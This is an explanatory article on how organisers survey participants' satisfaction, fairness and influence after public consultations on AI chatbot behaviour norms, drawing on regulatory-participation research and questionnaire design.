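# Participants' Ratings of Satisfaction, Fairness and Influence in Public Consultations on AI Behaviour

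## What participants are asked after a consultation on AI behaviour

In a public consultation on AI behaviour, a company, university or public body asks ordinary people how an AI system should act. The system is usually a chatbot, a program that converses with its users. Participants give their views on its behaviour norms, such as whether it must disclose that it is a machine, which topics it may discuss, whether it may play a user's romantic partner, and what it should refuse to do. Developers already write such norms down. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its norms as the Model Spec, which "defines how we want our AI models to behave" (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its comparable document a constitution.

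When a consultation ends, the organisers often use a short questionnaire, called the post-process survey, to ask participants whether they found the consultation worthwhile, whether they think the procedure was fair, and whether they believe their contribution counted. Each answer is a participant rating, meaning the participant's own judgement of the process rather than a record of what happened or an observer's view.

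### Who consults the public

The sponsor of a consultation is the company or public body that commissions it and receives its result. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, name Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, the tradition in political thought that seeks good collective decisions through reasoned discussion. Anthropic had written Claude's constitution itself and acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the system's values. It therefore worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to draw up a constitution from the preferences of people outside the company.

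Several sponsors can share one consultation. In November 2025, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports 503 participants from the United States and India, and announces a further forum for 2026. Between November 2025 and March 2026, a centre at McGill University in Montreal held four events with 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23, partly about chatbots. Global News' *Young Canadians want AI companies to make chatbots less addictive* (2026) reports that the recommendations went to the federal government. When one body runs a consultation and another could act on it, as here, a question such as "did you have influence?" needs to specify influence on whom.

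### From recruitment to decision

Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots followed the usual order of events. The Stanford lab designed the deliberations with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage.

To recruit participants, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them expressed interest in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and set aside the rest as a control group, who would answer the same opinion questions before and after the discussions without joining them. In total, 1,545 people took part.

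Participants then received briefing materials on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had vetted the materials. One proposal would let chatbots give offensive answers if the user knew to expect them, and another would limit chatbots to friendly companionship and rule out romance. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups, on a platform that managed the queue of speakers and nudged silent participants to speak. The groups also drafted questions, which panels of experts answered in plenary sessions. Participants then took the survey. A public report followed, and Meta then deliberated about what to do. Stanford and Meta followed the same order a year later with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges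 of Generative AI*.

Other organisers used voting in place of the discussion held in Meta's forum. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's project, in which participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on rules that other participants had written. They could stop after 40 rules and add rules of their own. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes a process concerning chatbot conversations about mental health. Participants first had a lesson on the subject, then reflected on difficult cases and proposed good and bad outcomes. About ten people voted on each statement, and a statistical method predicted how everyone else would have voted.

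OpenAI's consultation was even less like a meeting. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible chatbot replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. Researchers inferred from the rankings how the document should change, as did an AI model in a parallel procedure, and OpenAI did not ask participants to check the final proposals. Participants therefore saw only the first step. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a questionnaire about whether the whole procedure was fair, and participants would have had little basis for answering one.

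### Why the survey comes too early for some questions

Participants usually take the post-process survey after the last discussion and before the sponsor's decision. Meta's forum took place on 28 and 29 October 2023, the survey followed it, and Stanford's report is dated April 2024. Meta says its forums often address long-term questions, so acting on the findings can take time and affect several decisions. Participants who rate such a forum when it ends cannot know what effect it will have.

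Participants often cannot know the result when they fill in the questionnaire. The main product of a deliberative poll, the method Stanford uses, is a tally of participants' opinions after discussion. Each participant knows what the eight or ten people in their own group said and can only guess what the other participants concluded.

When participants are asked at the end of the day about their influence on the sponsor, they can only predict it. In the dialogues described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the organisers closed each session by explaining how it fitted into the larger project and then asking participants three questions. One was about enjoyment or meaning, one was about trust in the process, and one was about whether participants believed that their contributions *would be* used appropriately. Answers to the last question depend on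 what the organisers have just told participants and on what participants already think of such organisations.

After participants in OpenAI's project had left, internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI also said that a change was less likely to pass the higher it stood in the Model Spec's ranking of instructions. When participants finished the last prompt, they could not have known which of their preferences would be adopted.

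The early date does suit other questions. Participants can best judge the briefing, the moderation and how their group behaved when they have just experienced them. Problems arise when organisers mix these questions with ones that the early date doesn't suit, then report all the answers as if they were equally well founded. Organisers can also ask again after the sponsor has decided, as a later section discusses.

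### Six measures and one participant

Evaluators use several measures that sound alike, and an invented participant helps to separate them. Ines spends a Saturday in a consultation on a companion chatbot. Her group has to vote on whether the chatbot may carry on a romance with a user who knows it is a machine. She argues that it should not. Everyone gets the same time to speak, and the moderator puts her best point to the experts, but most of the group votes to allow it. Ines enjoyed the day and is pleased that she could hold her own in the discussion, but she is fairly sure the company will do what it had already planned.

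| Measure | Definition | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How content a participant is with the experience, the result or both | High for the day, low for the vote |
| Perceived procedural fairness | A participant's judgement that the way the group reached its decision was fair | High |
| Outcome favourability | How close the result is to what the participant wanted | Low |
| Perceived influence | A participant's belief that their input affected the result | Low |
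| Internal efficacy | A person's belief that they are able to understand and take part in public decisions | High |
| External efficacy | A person's belief that institutions respond to people like them | Low |

If the organisers ask Ines only "how satisfied were you?", she has to choose whether to rate the day or the vote, and nobody who reads her answer will know which she rated. Researchers also mean different things by "satisfaction". *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 746 people in the United States tried three AI-assisted ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. Its main satisfaction questions came from a questionnaire on usefulness, satisfaction and ease of use, so participants were judging the process much as they might judge a tool. Chang and colleagues asked Meta's participants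 how valuable the small groups, the briefing materials, the plenary sessions and the event as a whole had been. The next section covers the dispute over whether satisfaction of any kind is the right standard for a consultation.

Fairness also has parts. Anthis and colleagues draw on the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt, who separated the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its outcome. Ines can think the procedure was fair, and the outcome too because the majority got its way, but still dislike the outcome. Political scientists call her willingness to accept it anyway "losers' consent". People do not always separate these judgements. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of group decisions with AI support, one interviewee accepted a result as fair because it "was what the majority wanted", while another tied the sense of having had a voice to getting their way.

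Unlike the other measures, outcome favourability is something an evaluator can often calculate. Anthis and colleagues did this in a separate set of trials, in which AI agents argued on behalf of simulated people over how to split a budget among four priorities. They took the gap between what a person wanted and what the group chose for each priority, added up the four gaps, halved the sum and subtracted it from 100, so a score of 100 means that the group adopted the person's budget exactly. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 per cent each, the gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, and the score is 80.

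The team was able to use this score to study influence only because it had randomly varied the agents' instructions. If agents with one kind of instruction end up closer to their person's wishes on average, the instruction must have made the difference. A single score cannot show influence, because someone who already wanted what everyone else wanted will score close to 100 without saying anything.

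Perceived influence is a participant's belief that they affected a result, which could be the group's vote or the company's response. Ines may think she influenced the vote because she persuaded two people in her group, even though she lost. Her low mark in the table is for influence on the company. If a questionnaire asks about "the result", she has to decide which of the two the organisers mean.

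The two kinds of efficacy concern more than the event itself. Internal efficacy is whether Ines feels able to deal with questions like this one. External efficacy is whether she thinks institutions listen to people like her, which is harder to measure in consultations on AI than in most town meetings. Political scientists developed the idea with governments in mind, but the institution in Ines's consultation is a private firm. She might believe that her city council listens and that chatbot companies do not, and an evaluator who asks only about "those in charge" would miss the difference.

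### Advice, binding results and legitimacy

Ines's doubt may come partly from her temperament, but it comes more from the rules of the exercise. In a consultative process, the sponsor considers the result but doesn't have to follow it. In a binding process, the sponsor has committed beforehand to carry out whatever the participants decide. Meta says that its forums "inform" its products and policies, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* uses the phrase "public consultation". Anthropic went further in its instructions to voters, telling them that the company would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", though that sentence leaves open how the company would choose among hundreds of votes for and against.

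*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that writers on participation in AI often refer to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which ranks forms of participation by the power they give citizens and puts consultation well below the top. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and Anthropic's project as "initial steps" and a promising direction for the democratic governance of AI. Participants in a binding vote can point to the resulting rule as evidence of their influence, but when a vote is consultative, the sponsor decides whether to follow it, so high ratings for influence may reflect confidence in the sponsor more than anything the participants did.

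A survey can also measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker or a decision deserves acceptance, but it can't settle normative legitimacy, which is whether the decision-maker or decision does deserve acceptance, whatever people believe. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article from the *California Law Review*, argues on normative grounds that certain decisions should not be left to an AI company at all. It argues that whether to use AI to pick bombing targets is a matter for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and that a very thorough company constitution makes things worse because it appears to settle what citizens should still be arguing about. This objection would stand even if the company held a well-run forum on the subject and every participant went home content, because it concerns who has the right to decide.

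The two senses of legitimacy are easy to confuse. OpenAI lists "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations of its project and explains that people may find a heavily automated procedure hard to interpret. That could mean that the public would not trust the procedure, or that the procedure would not deserve their trust. A survey provides evidence only about whether people trust it.

### Why sponsors and evaluators use these surveys

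These questions are appealing partly because they add little cost. By the time the survey goes out, the sponsor has already paid for the expensive work of finding participants, briefing them and getting them into a discussion, and a few more questions add only minutes. Meta had to survey participants after its forum anyway, to see whether their opinions had changed, and the organisers of the 2023 dialogues asked only three questions per session. The answers also come in quickly, whereas tracing a forum's effect on a product means waiting for the product to change and then working out why it did.

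Ratings also make comparison easier. Chang and colleagues converted their evaluation questions to a scale from 0 to 10 where they could, which let them compare four countries. Anthis and colleagues gave the same people the same questionnaire after each of three processes. A 7 may not mean the same thing in Brazil as in Germany, but readers can take in ratings more quickly than transcripts. The Stanford team included participants' verdict on the event among the four key takeaways at the front of its report on the Meta forum.

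*Surveys Considered Harmful?* finds that people who answer surveys in AI research typically have no way to see the results, comment on them or change the final report. Consultation organisers can do better because they know who took part and can write to them again. If they don't, a participant who rated the day highly and the company poorly won't learn how others rated them, or whether anyone noticed the difference in her ratings.

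## Deciding what the ratings are meant to show

Suppose participants rate a consultation on chatbots 8 out of 10 on average. The sponsor could cite that figure to claim that the organisers ran the event well, that participants accept the resulting norms, or that the norms are good. The figure is fair support for the claim that the event was well run, but very little support for the claim that the norms are good. An evaluator has to decide which claim the ratings are meant to support before writing the questionnaire, because the claim determines what to ask and when.

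Cary Coglianese, who teaches administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, has long urged evaluators to stop relying on participant surveys to evaluate public participation. He made the argument in a working paper, *Is Satisfaction Success* (2002), published it again as a book chapter in 2003, and adapted it for an essay in The Regulatory Review, *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success* (2014). He was writing about American regulation, where agencies involve the public through hearings, written comments, advisory committees and negotiated rulemaking. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings together the groups that a rule will affect and tries to agree the text with them.

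### Coglianese's case against satisfaction

Researchers often judge mediation by asking the parties whether they are satisfied. Coglianese thinks this may suit a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, because the dispute is theirs and they live with the settlement. Disputes over regulation are about public policy, which also affects people who take no part in them. If twenty negotiators are happy with a rule on air pollution, that doesn't show whether the rule is good for everyone else who breathes the air. The difference is one of degree, since a settlement between landlord and tenant can make life worse for the neighbours, and a public dispute over a waste dump includes residents with grievances of their own. The usefulness of satisfaction ratings therefore depends on how much of the decision's effect falls on the people who answer the survey.

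A survey of participants gives an incomplete picture of a consultation even when everyone answers honestly, because it leaves out the people who didn't take part. In *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, Beierle and Cayford (2001) coded 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions. Dispute resolution, in which a small group works towards consensus, did much better than hearings and other looser methods at goals such as resolving conflict and building trust, but only among the people who took part. It did far worse at extending those benefits to the wider public. Participants resembled the public socioeconomically in only a quarter of all the cases, and organisers tried to consult people outside the group in fewer than half. The published cases are somewhat biased towards successes, but Beierle and Cayford found that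 this didn't change their main conclusions.

Coglianese also objects that satisfaction is hard to measure and interpret, partly because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. People who have given months to a negotiation may not want to conclude that they wasted their time, so they may think better of the result than it deserves. Evaluators also have nothing to compare a rating with. A 7 out of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same people would have given an ordinary rule. *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions* (Beierle, 1998) describes a 1995 report in which Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein, who studied negotiated rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), measured participants' satisfaction but left out baselines because they were so difficult to identify.

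A policy may satisfy the people who made it because it is a worse policy. A group can settle on the lowest common denominator, or its members can talk one another into believing in a poor plan. Coglianese's essay adds that governments regulate to change how firms behave when private interests diverge from society's, so firms should not find regulation very satisfying. Firms are also better organised than other groups and take part more often, so a high average rating may largely reflect the satisfaction of those the rule was meant to constrain.

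He supports this with two cases. In the early 1990s, the EPA negotiated standards for cleaner petrol with carmakers, oil companies and environmentalists, who all signed the agreement. MTBE, the main additive in the new petrol, then turned up in groundwater across the country. In California, legislators restructured the electricity market in the 1990s after extensive public participation. Their compromise capped household prices but let wholesale prices float, which caused havoc when wholesale prices rose.

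These cases show that satisfied participants can be wrong, but not how often. Coglianese chose them because they failed, and in the petrol case he takes participants' signatures as a sign that they were satisfied. The argument about firms also has a weakness, because a firm may be content with a rule that cuts pollution just as much at a lower price. According to The Living Library's summary, *Regulatory Democracy Reconsidered* links direct access to environmental rulemaking with lower costs for industry, which could come from weaker rules or better-designed ones.

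One direct test of whether participants' views follow results is *Comparing stakeholder perceptions with empirical outcomes from negotiated rulemaking policies* (2016). It covers five American plans, negotiated by fishermen, environmentalists, scientists and officials, to stop fishing crews from accidentally catching whales, dolphins and porpoises. The researchers compared the negotiators' judgements of success with long-term records of the animals caught. The judgements generally matched the records, and the rankings of the plans were comparable for three of the five. However, the researchers concluded that such judgements can reflect outcomes accurately without necessarily predicting them. The participants were specialists, and the researchers credit the match partly to efforts to educate and involve them. Their situation differs greatly from that of a member of the public who rates a chatbot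 forum an hour after it ends.

Coglianese would have evaluators look instead at the effectiveness, efficiency and equity of the decisions that each form of participation produces. A decision is effective if it solves the problem, efficient if its benefits justify its costs, and equitable if it distributes both fairly. These are better standards for a rule on petrol, but they take time to apply. An evaluator looking at the petrol agreement in the week it was signed would have had no leaks to measure, and could only have forecast the rule's effects.

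### What can be said for asking participants

Only participants can report whether they understood the briefing, felt pressure to agree or took offence at something the moderator said. But observers notice some things that participants miss, as they did at *GM Nation?*, the British government's 2003 public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. In *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008) describe surveying people at the debate's six main public meetings and sending an observer to each. At the end of the meetings, 71 per cent of respondents agreed that it had been clear what they were supposed to be doing. The observers rated the explanation of the task lower, because facilitators gave almost no reasons for the choice of topics and some people didn't understand why the meeting took the form it did. The survey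 question was about participants' own confusion and was too crude to pick up what the organisers had left out.

Treating people fairly also matters in itself. A moderator who ridicules someone's poor English wrongs that person even if the consultation produces an excellent norm, and an evaluator who looks only at the norm will not find out. This is a strong reason to ask about respect, but a survey can only show whether people felt fairly treated. People tend to judge a procedure fairer when they have been allowed to speak (the voice effect), so they could feel fairly treated even in a meeting where the organisers had set the agenda to suit themselves.

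Another defence is that consultations are partly meant to produce acceptance. Freeman and Langbein (2000) made this case in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, two years before Coglianese's working paper. They used Kerwin and Langbein's EPA study, which by then included a comparison with ordinary rulemaking. People who negotiated a rule reported more learning, better rules and higher satisfaction than people who took part in the ordinary process. Participants rated the process about 0.3 points higher on an 11-point scale for each extra point of benefit they thought the rule brought their organisation, but the advantage of negotiation remained when the researchers allowed for this. Freeman and Langbein call the gain a "legitimacy benefit" and define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it.

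They had also considered cognitive dissonance and thought it largely irrelevant. They argue that if negotiation makes people more willing to accept a rule, that is a benefit whatever the psychological cause, unless the cause itself is bad. They add that 95 per cent of participants named something they disliked, which does not suggest that they were determined to be pleased.

This defence is convincing when participants can obstruct the decision. An oil company that accepts a rule is less likely to sue over it and more likely to comply, and an environmental group that accepts it may also decide not to sue. A thousand randomly recruited chatbot users have no such power, and they can't accept a norm on behalf of other users. Their acceptance matters mainly as a sign of how the wider public would respond if it knew what they knew. Beierle and Cayford report that even in environmental disputes,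 agencies sometimes revisit or reject negotiated decisions during implementation, when people who weren't part of the negotiations get involved.

Freeman and Langbein make an exception for satisfaction gained by misleading people. If a company runs a pleasant event to make people content with a norm it has already chosen, it is misleading them, and an evaluator should not count their contentment as a benefit, even though it is real.

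Ratings can also help organisers fix problems in a process, and Coglianese agrees that they provide useful feedback for this purpose. In the *GM Nation?* survey, for example, 78 per cent of the people who answered at the meetings agreed that the way the event was run had let them have their say, but 72 per cent disagreed that the government would take the feedback seriously. An overall satisfaction score might have hidden this difference. The separate answers suggest that the moderation was adequate and that the organisers needed to deal with the government's credibility. The free-text answers were more specific, with 98 people complaining about the lack of publicity, 55 about the lack of time and 48 about the lack of information, usually because there were no experts to consult.

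If a sponsor uses ratings to find problems, a low score only has to prompt someone to look for a fault, and little time is lost if there is none. Using ratings as proof of success is more demanding, because high scores then have to reflect the quality of the result, including for people who were not surveyed. A survey good enough for finding problems will rarely meet that standard. Low scores are also more useful than high ones for finding problems, and Rowe and colleagues expected negative comments to be more informative than positive ones about what organisers should change.

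### Ratings as one criterion among several

Most evaluators can use both a satisfaction score and a study of the decision's effects. Beierle, who worked at the research institute Resources for the Future, proposed judging public participation by six "social goals", which serve society as a whole and not just the parties. Satisfaction with the outcome is one of several questions under the goal of better decisions. Participants' answers also help evaluators judge most of the other goals, always alongside other kinds of evidence.

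| Goal | Evidence beyond participants' answers | What participants can add |
|---|---|---|
| Educate the public | How many people the information reached | Whether they felt they knew enough to contribute |
| Bring public values into decisions | Whether the agency used the input, and whom participants represented | Whether they felt they had an effect |
| Improve the quality of decisions | New facts, corrected mistakes, new options | Whether they prefer the outcome to the likely one without participation |
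| Build trust in institutions | Whether the public would accept less oversight next time | Whether they think the agency competent and committed to the public interest |
| Reduce conflict | Lawsuits, public opposition, how long agreements last | Whether relations with opponents improved |
| Be cost-effective | Money and time, compared with other methods | What taking part cost them |

Beierle applied the goals to an advisory board for the clean-up of Fort Ord, a military base in California. The board had a fairly balanced membership, met early and talked to officials face to face, so it would have done well on a checklist of good procedure. But arguments over bylaws paralysed it, and half of its original public members left before their terms ended. Many members did not know whether its decisions bound the Army. Army officials considered the board a fiasco, while activists could count it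 a success to the extent that they had made their opposition known. A satisfaction survey at the end would have missed the members who had left, and the answers of those who stayed would have depended largely on which side they were on.

Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer based their criteria, which Rowe and colleagues used for *GM Nation?*, on what writers on public participation say a good exercise requires. Their acceptance criteria concern whether people are likely to see the exercise as fair. Participants should represent the affected public, the organisers should be independent, involve the public early and be open about how they make decisions, and the exercise should have a real effect on policy. Their process criteria concern how well the organisers run the exercise: whether participants have the resources and clear task they need, whether there is a structure for reaching decisions, and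 whether the exercise is worth its cost.

Rowe and colleagues turned eight of the nine criteria into questions and dropped cost-effectiveness, because asking participants about it did not seem sensible. They then checked which answers to the short questionnaire tended to rise and fall together. Answers about influence, early involvement, openness and independence formed one group, and answers about time, information, the task and having a say formed another. Participants could evidently approve of how a meeting was run while doubting that it would achieve much. The researchers expected answers about representativeness to fall in the first group, but they fell in the second.

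Participants' answers are better evidence on some criteria than on others. They know whether they had enough time, but they can only predict whether the consultation will affect policy, as Rowe and Frewer's criterion of influence requires. An evaluator can check representativeness without asking participants to rate it. About two thirds of respondents at the *GM Nation?* meetings had a degree, compared with a fifth of British adults under 75, and a separate national survey found more favourable views of GM food than participants held.

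Both schemes reflect Coglianese's point that participants' satisfaction can't settle whether a consultation succeeded. Beierle disagrees with him about what counts as a result. If a town's residents learn how to question an agency's scientists, Beierle counts that as an outcome of the participation, even if the agency's decision doesn't change.

### Applying both sides to norms for AI

Under Coglianese's distinction between private disputes and public policy, some AI norms are closer to private disputes and others to public policy. If a chatbot lets each user choose how blunt its answers are, the problem is close to being the user's own, so it makes sense to measure user satisfaction. But most norms put to a consultation apply to everyone who uses the system, and some affect people who don't use it, such as the target of an offensive message that a chatbot helped to write. Even if every participant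 in Meta's forum had been delighted, the company would still have known very little about how well the norms would suit its other users.

His worry about contented firms also applies differently to AI consultations, where the participants are mostly ordinary users and the norm would constrain the company. Satisfied users are therefore not a sign of a weak norm in the way that satisfied oil refiners might be. They could still like a norm for poor reasons, such as enjoying a chatbot that always agrees with them. The sponsor's satisfaction would be more suspicious, but consultations don't usually survey the sponsor.

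His alternative is also harder to apply to AI. Effectiveness is easiest to judge where people agree on what failure looks like, as they did about petrol additives in drinking water. This is true of some AI norms. A company that requires its chatbot to disclose that it is a machine can measure whether fewer users mistake it for a person. A rule allowing the chatbot to play a romantic partner is harder to judge. Researchers could count the hours people spend with such a partner, but supporters of the rule may see those hours as a comfort while opponents see them as a harm, and more data would not settle that disagreement.

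Beierle faced a similar problem in environmental policy, where he thought costs and benefits usually couldn't be calculated against a baseline. He settled for evidence that participation had added something useful, such as a corrected mistake or an option nobody had considered. Evaluators of AI consultations can do the same by comparing the draft norm with the final one and identifying which changes came from participants. Satisfaction ratings are not a substitute for a measure of how good a norm is, even though there is no agreed measure.

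In an invented case, a company asks 400 users whether its chatbot should alert a user's emergency contact when the user seems to be in danger. The participants think of lonely teenagers and elderly parents, discuss the idea by video call over a weekend, and vote for it by 380 to 20. They give the event an average of 9 out of 10, and nearly all of them call it fair. For some users, however, the emergency contact is a violent partner. When one such user asks the chatbot how to leave safely, the company alerts the partner. People in that position are unlikely to join a weekend video call, and none of them took part in the consultation.

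Every rating in this survey could be accurate, because the event may well have been enjoyable and fair. Including some of the people at risk would have made little difference to the average. If eight of the 400 participants lived with a violent partner and gave the event 0 while the rest still gave it 9, the average would fall from 9 to 8.8.

Coglianese's criteria do better, since assessing equity requires asking who bears the harm. But suppose the chatbot sends 20,000 alerts a year and 1,500 of them reach an abuser. The company would struggle to discover this, because its records list a name and phone number but not the relationship. Even with the correct count, it would have to decide how many timely rescues justify one alert to an abuser, and people who agree on the numbers could disagree about that. The chatbot could ask the user's permission before each alert, which would protect people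 with violent partners but fail a user who is too ill to reply.

The survey could have helped if the organisers had used it to look for faults. An open question such as "Which people not here today might this rule harm?" could have led a participant, perhaps a social worker, to mention violent partners. That answer would have been more useful to the company than the average rating of 9, provided somebody read it before the company switched the alerts on.

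## Writing questions on satisfaction, fairness and influence

Once evaluators know which claim the ratings must support, they decide what to measure, what participants should judge, whether to use one question or several, which answers to offer and when to ask. They often borrow questions that psychologists, usability researchers and political scientists wrote for workplaces, software and elections, and some of the wording fits a consultation on AI behaviour poorly.

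### What participants are judging

In survey research, a construct is what a question is meant to measure. Satisfaction and perceived fairness are constructs, and participants can apply either to the discussion, the result or the sponsor. The question therefore has to say which of these three it is about. Otherwise participants have to choose for themselves, as Ines did between rating the day and rating the vote.

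After each of the three processes they compared, Anthis and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement that they were satisfied with the outcome, which they explained in the survey as "how the budget was allocated". Participants rated a separate statement about satisfaction with the process, so someone who enjoyed the discussion but disliked the budget could report both.

How a survey describes a process can also bias its ratings. At the end of the same study, participants rated all three processes on scales from 1 to 10. The survey described the direct discussion, which participants had joined themselves, as working with an AI drafting agent "to create a policy based on your views". It described the process in which one AI system wrote the policy as reasoning "without any additional input", although that system had first interviewed the participant and drew on their views too.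 These descriptions may have widened the preference for the direct discussion, but they can't account for all of it, because participants also preferred it on the questionnaires they filled in straight after each process.

DemocracyNext's *Assembly Member Questionnaire* reproduces a survey from the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021). The survey is for members of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate and make recommendations. Members rate how far they felt that they and their views were heard, and separately how far their contributions "made it into the recommendations". They also imagine that they are the decision-maker and choose how many of the recommendations they would carry out, which is a good way to measure their opinion of the recommendations apart from their opinion of the event.

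The same questionnaire has members explain in their own words what will happen next to the recommendations. A participant who wrongly believes the result binds the company may rate their influence highly, and without such a question the evaluator would not discover the mistake.

### Borrowed questions and what they miss

Questions on procedural fairness often come from the scale that Jason Colquitt published in 2001 and tested on students and employees. People answer its seven questions on a scale from 1 ("to a small extent") to 5 ("to a large extent"). Colquitt based two of them on the work of John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s and argued that people want control over what they can say and over the outcome. One concerns whether people could express their views and feelings, and the other whether they had influence over the outcome. The other five follow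 rules for fair procedures that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal set out in 1980: consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information, a chance to appeal and ethical standards.

Anthis and colleagues used five of the seven. Their question on influence was "Have you had influence over the outcome arrived at by", followed by the name of the process. This measures whether participants felt they had influenced the budget, which an AI agent drafted. It doesn't measure influence over a sponsor, and this experiment had no sponsor waiting to spend the money. The answers also start at "to a small extent", as Colquitt's do, so people who felt they had no influence couldn't answer accurately, and many participants in a consultative process may feel that way.

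The researchers left out the questions on expressing one's views and on appealing. They were comparing people who spoke for themselves with people represented by an AI agent, and a question on expressing views might have separated those groups better than any other. On the five questions they kept, the fairness ratings of the two processes did not differ significantly. Participants were also poorly placed to answer some of these questions. They could hardly tell whether the organisers had applied each process consistently, for example, because they went through it only once. The combined fairness score includes the answer on influence, so an evaluator has to look at the individual answers to see whether people thought a process was fair but gave them no influence.

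Anthis and colleagues adapted their satisfaction questions from the Usefulness, Satisfaction and Ease of Use (USE) questionnaire, which the usability researcher Arnold Lund wrote for products and published in 2001. In its satisfaction part, people rate their agreement with seven statements, for example that they are satisfied with the product, that it is fun to use and that they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers kept five of the statements and replaced "it" with the name of the process. Participants rated, for example, whether a process was "wonderful", was "pleasant to use" and "works the way I want it to work".

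These statements measure how much participants liked a consultation well enough. But a fair vote often doesn't work the way any one voter wants, and a discussion about suicide or domestic violence can be worth having without being pleasant. If an organiser improves a consultation by adding a harder expert session, its USE score might fall.

The standard questions on efficacy come from American election surveys. Richard Niemi, Stephen Craig and Franco Mattei tested four questions on internal efficacy in 1991, using the 1988 National Election Study. Respondents rate how much they agree that they are well qualified to take part in politics, understand the important issues, could do as good a job in public office as most people, and are as well informed as most people. The usual statements for external efficacy are that people like the respondent have no say in what the government does and that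 public officials don't care much what such people think.

After a consultation run by a chatbot company, an evaluator has to replace "the government" with "AI companies" in the original statements, and can then no longer compare the answers with those from election surveys. Another problem is that the statements on internal efficacy are worded positively and those on external efficacy negatively, so a person who tends to agree with everything will seem to feel both competent and ignored. An evaluator might easily mistake this for a finding, since people who learned a lot at a consultation and distrust its sponsor would be expected to give the same answers.

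*AI and Collective Decisions* comes closer to measuring perceived legitimacy. Its participants voted on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, saw a decision on each, and then rated statements about trust, feeling heard, understanding the decisions and willingness to abide by them. One statement on trust was "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process". Some people will take "legitimacy" to mean that the organisers counted honestly, and others that the decision deserves acceptance. The ambiguity mattered in this experiment because the researchers had arranged for every decision to go against the participant, and some interviewees had wondered whether the percentages were real. The survey would record a participant's justified doubts about the count as low trust.

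Another difficulty is that the statements on abiding by decisions were hypothetical. The 181 participants could not set the minimum wage, so their answers show only what they thought they would do. Asking users whether they would abide by a norm for a chatbot is even odder, since the norm constrains the chatbot, not the user. Users who dislike it can complain, put up with it or switch to another product. It makes more sense to ask whether they would find the company's decision acceptable.

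### One question or several

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* used a single statement for each thing it measured. Single questions are quick, and readers can see exactly what participants answered. But if participants misread the wording, the whole measure becomes less accurate. Researchers therefore often ask several questions about the same construct and average the answers, hoping that the quirks of each question will partly cancel out.

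This only works if the questions measure something in common. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much the answers to each question vary with how much people's total scores vary. For a scale with k questions, or items:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

Variance measures how widely the answers to one item spread around their average, and covariance measures how much the answers to two items rise and fall together. If the covariances between items are all zero, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total scores spread out more and alpha moves towards 1.

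If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.5, the item variances add up to 4. The variance of the total score is 10, because it also includes each item's covariance with the other three, which adds 12 terms of 0.5. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. Many researchers treat an alpha above about 0.7 as acceptable.

Alpha depends on the number of items as well as their quality. With the same variances and covariances, a two-item scale would have an alpha of 0.67 and an eight-item scale 0.89. Alpha also rises when items nearly repeat one another. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, the highest alpha among the four legitimacy measures is 0.93, for willingness to abide by decisions. Its five statements include one about abiding by the decisions participants had just seen and another about abiding by decisions from the same process on other issues.

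The lowest alpha is 0.55, for feeling heard. Two of its three statements are "I felt heard during this process" and "I felt that my input was valuable in this process". The third is "My own opinions and experiences were not reflected in any way by the proposals", and answers to it were only weakly related to answers to the other two. The researchers suspected poor wording, which is plausible, because people whose views were reflected have to disagree with a negative statement to say so. The statements may also measure different things, since feeling heard is a matter of voice and finding one's views in the proposals is closer to influence. Some participants had a long interview with an AI interviewer, which sharply raised their agreement that they felt heard but had almost no effect on what they thought of the proposals. If the statements do measure different things, the low alpha is a reason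 not to average the three.

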